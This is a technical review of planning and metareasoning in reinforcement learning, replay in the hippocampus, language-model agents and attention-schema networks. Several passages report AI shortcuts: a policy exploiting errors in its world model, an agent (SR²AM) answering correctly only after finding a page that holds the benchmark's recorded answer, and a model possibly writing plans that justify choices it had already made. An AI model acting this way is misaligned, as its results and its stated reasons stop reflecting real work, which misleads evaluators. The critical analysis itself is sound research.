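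Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, extends this work in two directions. The first is Skipper, a framework that divides a long task into easier sub-tasks. A generative model proposes intermediate states for the agent to aim at, and the agent plans a path through them. It can then ignore distant moments as well as irrelevant objects. A delivery robot using Skipper could plan to go from the storeroom to the lift and then to the dock without simulating each turn of its wheels.

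The second addition deals with a risk created by the first, which is that the generative model may propose a state the agent can't reach, such as the far side of a wall with no door. Zhao found that most planning agents accept such proposals without checking them and behave erratically as they pursue them. He added an evaluator that learns to estimate whether a proposed state is feasible, so that the agent can reject those that aren't. This improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent. The evaluator complements the bottleneck, which can exclude real things from a simulation but not imaginary ones.

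### When an ignored object matters

Ho and colleagues illustrate the typical failure with someone who wants to pull a coffee table across a living room. The person's construal includes the table but not the couch behind them, so the plan works in simulation. When they carry it out, they back into the couch.

The planner can detect this error only by comparing its simulation with something outside it. More rollouts won't help, because the couch is missing from all of them and the way will look clear in each one.

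It can do so before acting, by checking the finished plan against the full scene. This takes much less computation than planning with the full scene, because the check covers one route instead of all possible ones. In the storeroom, checking seven steps against four objects takes at most 28 comparisons. If a comparison reveals a collision, it also identifies the missing object, which the planner can add before trying again. The Just-in-Time model makes the same check at every step. As Chen and colleagues point out, the virtual agent may pass through an object it hasn't encoded, but comparing its path with the scene will expose the mistake.

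The planner can also compare its predictions with observations while it acts, like the robot that runs its internal simulator in step with its real movements. This catches things that were not visible beforehand, such as ice under snow, but only after the robot has started carrying out the plan, when it may already be sliding.

Both checks find obstacles more easily than opportunities. Suppose the storeroom has a side door that would halve the route, and the planner leaves it out of its construal. The longer route is still clear of obstacles, and the real trip goes as predicted. The robot gets no signal that it overlooked anything, just as the robot that always turns left never finds out about the widened door. To discover opportunities, a planner has to occasionally add objects to its construal without any sign that it needs them.

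### Inferring what a planner overlooked

An observer can sometimes infer from a planner's behaviour what its construal left out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turned value-guided construal into a method for doing this. Their motivating example was driving, where an assistance system would help more if it accounted for the hazards a driver tends to overlook.

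They assume that a driver chooses a construal $C$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(C\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{\text{VOR}(s,C)+H_\lambda(s,C)}.$$

The bias term $H_\lambda$ adds a fixed number of points for each object of a certain kind in the construal. A driver from a warm region might have a weight of $\lambda=-10$ for ice. Representing a fairly harmless patch of ice might improve this driver's value by 8 points after subtracting the penalty for representing it. The bias brings the total to −2, so the driver has only about a 12% chance of representing the patch. If another patch lies next to parked cars and representing it is worth 15 points, the total is 5 and the chance is over 99%. The driver therefore crosses the harmless patch without noticing it and steers round the dangerous one. With a weight of −100, the driver would overlook both.

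The observer infers the weights by calculating, for each possible set, how likely the observed driving would be, averaged over the construals the driver might have used. The observer then selects the set that makes the driving most likely.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for explaining behaviour, instead infers what the driver wants by assuming that the driver sees everything. Under that assumption, someone who drives over ice doesn't mind it, or even likes it. Other situations can distinguish the two explanations, because a driver who likes ice will make a detour to reach it, while a driver who overlooks ice will cross it only when it is on the way.

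Banerjee and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice and crossed two icy gaps between traffic cones about equally often. Even with an added reward for driving on ice between cones, inverse reinforcement learning's best explanation produced a driver who used only the first gap, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple driving world, the method recovered the weights for ice and cones well from 125 trips per driver. It did worse with the weight for parked cars. The 100-point penalty for hitting one outweighed most biases, so drivers with very different weights all avoided the cars. An observer can therefore learn least about a tendency to overlook the most dangerous objects, unless the tendency is strong enough to cause accidents.

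The researchers then used a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. In one highway scene, the simulated driver had to get past a slower vehicle. It drove almost as well when it could see only that vehicle as when it could see all of them, but when it could see only a vehicle behind it that didn't affect its route, it headed straight for its goal and crashed. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 short trips, about 12 minutes of driving. These biases concerned how other vehicles were moving relative to the driver's own.

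All the drivers in these tests were simulated, and they chose their construals by the same formula that the method inverts. This is the most favourable case for the method, and the evidence from falling balls suggests that people don't follow the formula exactly. The method also assumes that the observer knows what the driver wants and that the driver keeps a single construal for the whole trip. A real driver may overlook the ice at first, then notice it halfway and brake. An observer using this method could mistake this change for a weaker bias.

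## Deciding when to simulate and how far ahead

A planner that chooses its construal well can still waste time by simulating when it already knows the best action, or by simulating so far ahead that its predictions become useless. The delivery robot plans for about a second before each trip, but it could leave at once or plan for longer. A rollout can stop after a few metres or continue all the way to the dock.

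### The value of computation

In 1989 the computer scientists Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision in its own right, with a benefit and a cost. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thought, less the cost of that step. If the agent will act right after a computation $c$, this value is

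$$\text{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb E_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a\mid b')\Big]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\text{cost}(c).$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current beliefs, $b'$ is its beliefs after the computation, and $U(a\mid b)$ is the expected value of action $a$ given beliefs $b$. The formula averages over $b'$ because the agent doesn't know in advance what it will find out. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to the reasoning of language models.

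Suppose action A is worth 4, and action B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5. B's expected value is 3, so an agent that stops here takes A and gets 4. If it simulates B first, half the time it finds that B is worth 5 and takes it, and otherwise it keeps to A. The expected result is

$$0.5\times 5+0.5\times 4=4.5.$$

The simulation improves the decision by 0.5. If the penalty for running it is 0.3, its net value is 0.2, so the agent should run it. If the penalty is 0.6, its net value is −0.1, so the agent should take A without simulating.

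Simulating B is useful only because it might change the agent's choice. If B were equally likely to be worth −1 or 3, the agent would be just as uncertain about it, but simulating it would be pointless because A would be the better choice either way.

Accuracy matters for the same reason. Suppose the simulation of the original B gives the right value with probability $r$. After a result of 5, B is worth $5r+(1-r)=1+4r$ on average, which exceeds 4 only if $r$ is above 0.75. At $r=0.9$ the simulation improves the decision by 0.3, compared with 0.5 at $r=1$. At $r=0.7$ it does not improve the decision, since the agent would take A whatever the result.

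This way of valuing thought also changes which actions a planner should simulate. UCT, a common rule for directing a Monte Carlo tree search, is designed to limit losses on simulated actions. But those losses don't harm the real agent, and a planner that avoids them may be slow to discover that an unpromising action is good.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) assumes that computations affect only the agent's beliefs, so their only drawback is the resources they use. This assumption doesn't always hold for software agents. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which weighs benefits against drawbacks in the same way for agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that such an agent may have to act on its environment to get an observation. A tool can also return information and carry out actions at the same time. In these cases, the drawbacks of gathering information include any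 changes the agent makes in the process.

### Deciding whether to decide

To decide whether a simulation is worth running, an agent has to estimate what the simulation would reveal. That estimate also takes computation, so the agent could first try to decide whether the estimate is worth making, and so on without end.

*Learning to select computations* states the problem as a second decision process on top of the first. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are computations. Its rewards penalize computation and reflect the quality of the final choice. An exact solution would give the optimal policy for thinking, but *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) points out that this process can be harder to solve than the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) also calls finding the optimal sequence of computations intractable, but observes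 that some reasoning about what to compute can still work better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly.

The usual shortcut is to evaluate each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald used this single-step assumption in a program that played the board game Othello. The program always chose the search step with the highest estimated value. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to search.

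Russell and Wefald also showed that the single-step assumption is untenable in general. Suppose the delivery robot can take a route worth 4 points or a shortcut with two stretches, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 2.5 points. Simulating one stretch can't change the robot's choice, because even a good result raises the shortcut's expected value only to 3.75. If each simulation costs 0.1, the short-sighted value is −0.1 and the robot never starts. But half the time the first stretch turns out well, and simulating the second then raises the expected result from 4 to 4.5. The true value of the first simulation is therefore

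$$-0.1+0.5\times(0.5-0.1)=0.1.$$

*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) defines the value of computation by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards, and treats the short-sighted version as an approximation.

An agent can also learn when to plan. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar describe a neural network they built that controls its own planning as well as its actions. They assume that the benefits of planning must at least make up for the time it takes. Such a network does the heavy computation during training and can then judge quickly whether to plan. The regress ends in something like a habit, which the agent applies without first asking whether to apply it. Like other habits, it tends to be less reliable in new situations.

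### How errors build up

The length of a rollout matters because each simulated step starts from the result of the one before. If each step is right with probability 0.98 and errors are never corrected, all the steps are right with probability

$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82\quad\text{after 10 steps, and}\quad 0.98^{50}\approx 0.36\quad\text{after 50.}$$

Real errors are less uniform. Some disappear, as when the virtual robot starts slightly too far to the left but still follows the wall to the correct door. Others grow with distance, so a heading error of half a degree puts the robot about 9 centimetres off course after 10 metres. It may then be in a position that the model's training data didn't cover, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

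Very short rollouts can also fail to distinguish between plans. A robot that simulates only the first minute of each route predicts a loss of 1 point for both, because it wouldn't reach the dock until later. To tell the routes apart, it needs an estimate of what will happen after the last simulated step, which it usually learns from experience. The best rollout length depends on whether the model or this estimate is more reliable.

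### Branched rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, analysed this trade-off for an agent that simulates to practise and later acts without simulating. The agent collects real experience and trains a world model on it. It then picks states it has visited, runs a rollout of $k$ steps from each with its current policy, and uses the simulated results to improve the policy. Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts because they branch off from real experience. Even though a task may last 1,000 steps, the model's errors can build up over only $k$ steps.

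Let $\eta[\pi]$ be the return that policy $\pi$ really earns, and $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ the return under the branched rollouts. Janner and colleagues prove a bound that simplifies to

$$\eta[\pi]\ge\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[k\,\epsilon_m+\Big(2k+2+\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\Big)\epsilon_\pi\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The model error $\epsilon_m$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth in the situations where the agent collected its data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the agent's own policy has changed since then. Both are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions.

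A change in the agent's policy causes two problems. The rollouts start from states that the old policy reached, and the new policy might reach different ones. The model also learned from the old policy's experience, so it may be less accurate in the states the new policy reaches. Longer rollouts reduce the first problem, because the agent spends more simulated steps following its new policy, but they make the second worse.

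In this bound, the second effect always wins. One more step changes the expression in square brackets by

$$\epsilon_m+(2-\gamma^k)\,\epsilon_\pi,$$

which is never negative. Taken literally, the best rollout length is therefore zero, and the agent should not use its model at all.

Janner and colleagues blame a pessimistic assumption about how fast the model loses accuracy as the policy changes. When they measured this, models trained on more data lost accuracy more slowly. They then derived a second bound with $\epsilon_{m'}$, the model's error under the current policy:

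$$\eta[\pi]\ge\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[k\,\epsilon_{m'}+\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\right].$$

Now another step helps as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is greater than $\epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

At 69 steps, the bound allows the real return to fall short by about $1{,}690\,r_{\max}$, although two returns can't differ by more than $200\,r_{\max}$ at this discount factor. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose to set the length in practice, so engineers still have to find a good length by experiment.

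In Janner and colleagues' experiments, short rollouts worked best. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet they gave worse results, and at 500 steps its predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the agent needed 300,000 real steps with the model to match the performance that the same learning algorithm reached in 3 million without it.

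A model can be more accurate in some places than in others, which a single rollout length doesn't account for. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on this method by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the length of each rollout to match. The delivery robot could then simulate many steps in the corridor it uses every day and only a few in a storeroom it has visited once.

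### How planners exploit model errors

When a planner chooses the option with the highest predicted value, that prediction tends to be too high, even if the model's errors are random. Suppose 100 routes are all worth 4 points, and the model's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 6.5 on average, but the planner will earn only 4 points by taking that route. With 20 routes, the highest estimate would average about 5.9. Comparing more routes therefore increases the overestimate, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate.

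Systematic errors are worse. If the floor plan omits a wall, the few routes that pass through it will look like excellent shortcuts, and a planner that searches for short routes will find them. Researchers call this model exploitation, and errors in the self-model can cause it too. A robot whose self-model leaves out drift will favour narrow gaps, where drift matters most. An agent that trains a policy in simulation can have the same problem, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns a high simulated return, including behaviour that works only because of the model's mistakes.

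Short rollouts give a policy less opportunity to exploit the model's errors. Janner and colleagues also trained several models on different samples of the data and picked one at random for each prediction, so a policy could not rely on a mistake that only one model made. On Hopper, returns in the model were highly correlated with returns in the real task. Across all the tasks, the models tended to underestimate the real returns, whereas exploitation would have made them overestimate. This is good evidence for short rollouts in training, but it doesn't cover planners that search long sequences of actions just before acting.

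### Which imagined step to take next

A planner doesn't have to start every simulation from where it stands. It can imagine an action at any place it remembers, update its estimate of that action's value, and move on to another place. Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, proposed a rule for choosing the next step. If the agent is at $s$ and the imagined action is at $s_k$, the improvement in the agent's expected return is

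$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i P(s_k\text{ after }i\text{ steps}\mid s,\pi_{\text{old}})}_{\text{need}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sum_a\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s_k)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s_k)\big]\,Q_{\text{new}}(s_k,a)}_{\text{gain}}.$$

Need is the number of times the agent expects to visit $s_k$, with later visits counting for less. Gain is how much better the agent would do there after the update. As *Exploring replay* explains, an update matters only if it changes the policy. If the delivery robot learns that the corridor is worth 6 points instead of 4 but would have taken it anyway, the gain is zero.

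Suppose the robot can think about either a junction it is about to reach, with a need of 0.9 and a gain of 0.5, or a distant storeroom, with a need of 0.1 and a gain of 3. Need times gain is 0.45 for the junction and 0.3 for the storeroom, so the robot should think about the junction. This product is the benefit part of the value of computation for a single imagined step.

Mattar and Daw used the rule to explain activity in the rat hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. Its place cells each fire when the rat is at a particular location. While the rat pauses or sleeps, these cells sometimes fire in rapid sequences that correspond to a path. Neuroscientists call this replay. According to the rule, replay before a run should mostly go forward, because need is highest for the places just ahead. After an unexpected reward, replay should go backward, because gain is highest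 for the place just before the reward and, once the agent has updated that place, for the one before it.

In a simulated navigation task, an agent that followed Mattar and Daw's rule produced sequences that resembled those of real place cells. But the rule has its own version of the regress, because calculating the gain from an update seems to require making the update first. Mattar and Daw say that their theory identifies the best memory in principle and does not describe how an agent would find it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* proposes selecting memories by how often the agent had each experience and by the layout of the space. This method avoids the hypothetical updates, though the agent learns slightly less well. Early in learning, it often produces the same sequences as Mattar and Daw's rule.

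### What replay experiments found

Some later experiments support the gain term. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* (2025), rats ran on a track with a reward at each end. When experimenters increased the reward at one end of a familiar track, backward replay rose there from 0.0033 to 0.0128 events per second but did not rise significantly at the other end. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025), replay during reward predicted rats' later choices around the time their preferences began to reverse. It did not predict them on an earlier day, when the rewards had changed but the preferences had not. This fits the idea that gain depends on changes in policy, though the comparison involved only four rats.

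*Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) fitted learning models to the choices of six rats. The models predicted choices better when they included replay that favoured surprising outcomes, but not when they included random replay or replay that favoured high expected rewards. This counts against the view that brains replay whatever was most rewarding. It doesn't favour Mattar and Daw's rule over prioritized sweeping, an older algorithm that also gives priority to the situations that lead up to a surprise (*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*).

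The best later test of the planning side was a study of people, *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After people learned the result of their choice, replay instead favoured paths they had visited less recently. Wimmer and colleagues interpret this as a way of preserving memories, a purpose that need and gain do not cover.

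Other explanations of replay do not assume that the brain calculates value. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, found that rats replayed a track more during sleep if they had run more laps on it, and less if they already knew it well. High need and low gain could explain these results, but the number of replay events while the rats were awake explained them more simply. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) models replay as ordinary recall. In this model, rewarding or novel events form stronger memories, so they are recalled more often. Finding that reward affects replay is therefore weak evidence that the brain computes gain.

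It is also unclear how often replay serves to compare options. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023), most replay happened at the main reward site between trials, and very little where rats had to choose an arm of the maze. *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, a review, reports that forward replay matches what rats do next when they are seeking a goal or avoiding danger, but much less when exploring or foraging at random. Goal-seeking rats occasionally replayed a path to somewhere else and then usually followed it, often away from the goal. A planner that scored its rollouts should have rejected those paths, so in these cases replay may reflect a choice the rat has already made.

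### A language model that regulates its own planning

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a language model to decide for itself when to plan. Their system, SR²AM, answers questions in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research, and it can search the web, read pages and run Python code. It has three parts:

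1. The configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act without planning.
2. The simulative planner writes a plan, which describes the current state, a proposed action and its predicted result, and sometimes further actions and results.
3. The actor does the detailed reasoning and calls a tool or gives the answer.

All three are stages in the text that a single language model writes, and the model's own knowledge serves as the world model. With $b$ again standing for the agent's beliefs, the probability that it makes the planning decision $u$, writes the plan $c$ and takes the action $a$ is

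$$P(u,c,a\mid b)=P(u\mid b)\times P(c\mid b,u)\times P(a\mid b,c).$$

The three factors belong to the configurator, the planner and the actor, in that order, so the plan comes before the action and influences it. In the training data for the main version, which has 30 billion parameters, the plans were written after the actions. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first solved problems with ordinary free-form reasoning. An annotator model then read each complete record, including the actions and their results, and wrote a plan for each step where it judged that the agent needed one. It was instructed not to alter or contradict the recorded action, and not to include specific later results. Deng and colleagues added these plans to the original reasoning, trained the smaller model on 10,787 such examples, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers.

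The trained system averaged 71.3% on 11 benchmarks, slightly below the 74.2% of MiroThinker, an agent of similar size. It used about 5,500 reasoning tokens (the units of text a language model writes) per problem, compared with 7,400 for Tongyi-DeepResearch, 11,300 for MiroThinker and 117,000 for ASearcher. Overall, it used 25.8 to 95.3% fewer than competitive agents of similar size. That range excludes weaker agents, some of which used fewer tokens than the trained system. WebSailor-32B, for example, used about 1,100 but scored 51.8%.

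Reinforcement learning increased the average planning horizon by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2 percentage points. Plans of two or more steps rose from 5.3% to 14.9% of turns, but most plans still covered a single step. The horizon grew most in science, by 32.7%, and least in web research, by 20.9%. Deng and colleagues had cut the training plans for web questions to at most two steps because web searches are hard to predict.

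### Do the written predictions drive the choice?

Deng and colleagues removed parts from the training examples to find out what each part contributes, and tested the resulting models on 330 questions, three times each. Only the model in the last row was trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training examples | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| Without free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8% |
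| Plans as unstructured text, without the sequence of states, actions and predictions | 4,602 | 65.2% |
| No option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| No limit on the horizon of web plans | 4,829 | 65.3% |
| Original reasoning only, without plans | 3,844 | 65.3% |
| Complete, followed by reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that every part contributes, but the evidence is strong only for free-form reasoning. Removing it lowers the score by 19.8 points, while removing the structured predictions lowers it by 1.4 and leaving out plans altogether lowers it by 1.3. With 990 runs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the runs are independent, so the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

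The option to skip planning saves tokens, but the model trained on the original reasoning used 22% fewer tokens than the complete version. SR²AM's large savings over other agents therefore probably come more from the reasoning it learned from its teacher than from the plans.

The way the plans were made is another reason for doubt. The annotator wrote each plan to fit an action the teacher had already chosen, and the training text placed the plan after the teacher's free-form reasoning. A model trained on such examples could learn to choose an action by free-form reasoning and then write a prediction that justifies it. Deng and colleagues did not compare the predicted states with what happened, but they suggest doing so in future work. But even accurate predictions might have no effect on the model's choice.

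Experiments with a smaller version, trained differently, are somewhat more favourable. Its training examples were logs of separate planning and reflection modules at work, so these plans did come before the actions. Models trained on these examples scored 1.2 to 3.5 points higher than models trained on the same teacher's actions paired with unstructured reasoning. But the second set lacked the teacher's own reasoning, which another model had to fill in, so the two sets differed in more than structure.

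One example that Deng and colleagues use to illustrate better planning is less impressive than it looks. The question asks how many nonindigenous crocodiles people found in Florida from 2000 through 2020, according to a government database. SR²AM counted seven, planned to verify the number, and searched the web. The plan changed its answer only because the search turned up a page with the benchmark's own recorded answer, six, which the model then gave.

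*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested simulation more directly, with language agents that had to combine several online tools. The baseline agent called the real tools one at a time and reacted to the results. The other agents simulated the tools' responses to make a complete plan, then carried it out without revising it. All six simulating configurations chose tools better than the baseline, with scores from 41.0 to 60.3 against 36.4. But they fulfilled fewer of the task's requirements, scoring 31.4 to 38.5 against 46.8. The configuration that used the most tokens used 302,000 per task, about six times as many as the baseline. Because the simulating agents also couldn't revise their plans while acting, the experiment can't separate the effect of poor predictions from the loss of real feedback. Simulating a few steps, acting, and then planning again would probably work better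 for tasks like these.

### Knowing what thinking costs

SR²AM's reward during reinforcement learning depended on the correctness and format of its output. It did not penalize the amount of thinking, although limits on length and the number of steps still applied. The reward therefore did little to train the configurator to stop checking an answer that was already good enough.

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the system was asked for the French equivalent of the Gaulish name "Odobeccus" and found the correct answer in its first search. Before reinforcement learning, it accepted the answer after one more search and got the question right in all three attempts. After reinforcement learning, it used more than 60 messages looking for confirmation, gave the answer in the wrong format, and failed all three times. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs to learn when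 to stop.

To estimate how much time and computation its thinking will take, an agent needs a model of its own resources. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) argue that autonomous machines must model themselves as well as their environment, because every physical system has limited computing power, memory and time. Their system receives information about its own operation alongside the inputs from its sensors. It can then predict its own reactions, change the priorities of its goals, and move processor time to the most urgent ones. When resources run short, it should perform less well rather than fail outright. They built a prototype that learned to take part in real-time dialogue with people by observing such dialogue.

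Suppose the delivery robot's rollouts normally take 30 milliseconds each, so it can run 30 in 0.9 seconds. Its resource model predicts that they will take 90 milliseconds today, because the processor is also tracking a person in the corridor, so the robot can run only ten in the same time. For the original narrow door, with its 40% chance of a jam, this raises the chance that the rollouts make the door look better than the corridor from 0.6% to 4.6%. That mistake loses 3.8 points on average, so running the other 20 rollouts would improve the decision by about 0.15 points. They would take 1.8 seconds, and at 1 point per minute the robot would lose 0.03 points to the delay. It should run them, unless it needs the processor to track the person.

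## Modelling one's own attention

An agent's attention affects how well its actions turn out, so a planner may gain from predicting it. Suppose the delivery robot jams in the widened door on 10% of trips when it is processing the image of the door frame, but on 40% when a passer-by has drawn its attention away. If such a distraction has probability $q$, the short route is worth

$$7-17\,(0.1+0.3q)=5.3-5.1q,$$

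because each jam turns a gain of 7 points into a loss of 10. The long route is still worth 4, so it is the better choice when $q$ is above about 0.25. A robot that can predict its attention can use the door when the building is quiet and avoid it at lunchtime. A robot that knows only its average rate of jamming has to choose the same route every time.

An attention schema is an agent's simplified model of its own attention. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have argued since 2011 that the human brain has one.

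### A body schema for attention

Attention schema theory starts from an analogy with movement. The brain keeps a body schema, a constantly updated model of the body's shape and position and of how the limbs will respond to commands. This model lets people know where their arms are with their eyes closed. Controlling movement is virtually impossible without a working body schema, as Wilterson and Graziano (2021) point out in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*.

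The brain also has to direct, hold and shift its attention. *Illusionism Big and Small* calls attention a "virtual appendage" that moves around and grasps objects in its own way. An attention schema would represent where attention is now and predict where it will go next, but it would not describe the attended object. The robot's schema might record that the robot is attending to the left side of the doorway, while its visual system identifies what is there.

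The theory claims that a model of attention helps an agent control its attention and, separately, that this model is the source of people's belief that they are conscious. *The attention schema theory* explains the second claim using the example of an apple. The brain represents the apple, and this representation wins the competition for further processing. The brain then adds to its description of the apple as red, round and in a particular place the fact that the person is attending to it. Because the brain's model of attention leaves out the mechanisms of attention, it depicts a simple, non-physical awareness of the apple, which the person then reports.

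Planning requires only the claim about control to be true. In *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, Thorat and Chopra (2026) stress that evidence for this claim does not automatically support the claim about consciousness. They also repeat an objection by the philosophers David Chalmers and François Kammerer that an incomplete model need not make experience seem impossible to explain physically. For example, the body schema leaves out muscles and tendons, yet few people conclude that their arms are non-physical.

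Experiments on people tend to test both claims at once. In a 2006 experiment that Thorat and Chopra count among the clearest, Tsushima and colleagues asked people to pick out two digits from a stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5% of the dots moved together, too few for people to tell the direction, performance dropped sharply. At 20% it recovered. People could apparently suppress the distraction only when it was strong enough to perceive. This links control of attention to awareness, but it supports an attention schema only if awareness is a sign of one. Alternatively, stronger motion might trigger suppression and awareness separately. With an artificial agent, researchers can add or remove a schema and measure control directly, without assuming anything about awareness.

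### Catching a ball in visual noise

Wilterson and Graziano trained neural networks to play a catching game on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The ball is a black square that starts in the top row and reaches the bottom in ten steps. It moves diagonally, then straight down, and the agent can't predict when it will turn. Noise turns each of the other squares black half the time, so the ball is very hard to see.

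The exception is a 3-by-3 attention window, which contains no noise. The window starts on the ball, and the agent then has to move it, one square at a time in any of eight directions. The agent also moves a paddle, three squares wide, along the bottom row. The agent gains 0.5 points for each step the ball is in the window and loses 0.5 for each step it isn't. It also gains 2 points for catching the ball and loses 2 for missing it.

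The attention schema was a second 10-by-10 grid that marked the window's current position and contained nothing about the ball. The agent also had a memory of every earlier step in the game. The experimenters trained five networks, each on 150,000 games.

With the schema, the networks scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking and 0.8 out of 2 for catching, which means they kept the ball in the window on 85% of steps and caught it in 70% of games. A paddle that never moved would catch it in 30%. When the experimenters blanked the schema after training, both scores fell sharply. That result alone proves little, because the networks had learned to depend on the schema. The more important comparison is with networks trained and tested without a schema, which scored only about 0.4 for tracking, or 54% of steps.

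These networks had the information they needed, since the window is visible in the main grid as a patch without noise. But its position is easy to get wrong, because the patch one square to the left shares six squares with the window, and its other three are all clear one time in eight. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or longer training might succeed without a schema. Their result shows that a schema makes control much easier for a small network to learn, but it doesn't show that control requires one.

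The experimenters also gave the network only a description of where attention is. Any ability to predict where attention would go had to develop in the network's connections, and the experimenters did not measure that ability separately.

### When an agent makes its own schema

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop a schema without being given one. Their second grid also contained a 3-by-3 square that started in the same position as the window, but the agent had to decide where to move it. The reward did not require the square to follow the window. They also used a different learning algorithm, removed the agent's memory of earlier steps, and allowed the window and the square to move only straight down or diagonally down to either side. The table gives the scores when noise turned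 each square black half the time.

| Second grid | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| The square moves at random during tests | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| The grid is absent during tests | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| The agent trains without the grid | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| The square always copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent relied on the square, though the square did not copy the window. To measure how much information the square carried, Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which of 64 positions the window was in. The network was right 61% of the time from the square alone, compared with 40% when the square moved at random. It was right 60% of the time from the main grid alone and 81% from both together. The square's hints therefore made up for what the agent couldn't see, and the agent played as well as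 one with an exact copy of the window.

The benefit depended on the noise. Moving the square at random did the most damage at 50% noise and less at lower and higher levels. With no noise, the ball is visible wherever it is, and when noise turns every square outside the window black, the window is obvious. A schema seems to help most when attention matters and the agent can't easily tell where its attention is. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each of five noise levels, so the exact peak is uncertain.

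The experimenters gave this agent a marker with the right shape and starting position, and the agent learned how to move it, so it would be too strong to say that the agent invented an attention schema. Because the agent had no memory, the marker was also one of the few places where it could store information between steps. Some of the benefit may have come from using the marker as memory, for instance to record which way the ball was moving. Piefke and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with an unstructured resource and with agents that have a memory.

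### Agents that have to predict each other

An agent that has learned to model its own attention might use that knowledge to model another agent's. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that groups of networks coordinated better when each had learned to predict its own attention. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) investigated why.

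In one experiment, networks learned to sort pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some also learned to predict their own attention, a task that counted for 5% of their training objective. A separate network, the judge, then had to distinguish the sorting networks' real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Observed network | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
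|---|---|---|
| With a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

On average, a schema added 22 percentage points when it was in the observed network and 6 when it was in the judge, so it mainly made a network's attention easier for others to recognise. The schema did not help the networks sort pictures, which suggests that it did not simply make them more capable.

The larger effect may arise simply because scrambling is easier to detect in a sparse attention pattern. The networks with a schema had an extra set of layers, absent from the other networks, that switched some attention values off, and the judge received the resulting sparser patterns. Comparing the networks with a schema to ones that had the extra layers but did not learn to predict their attention would show whether self-prediction matters.

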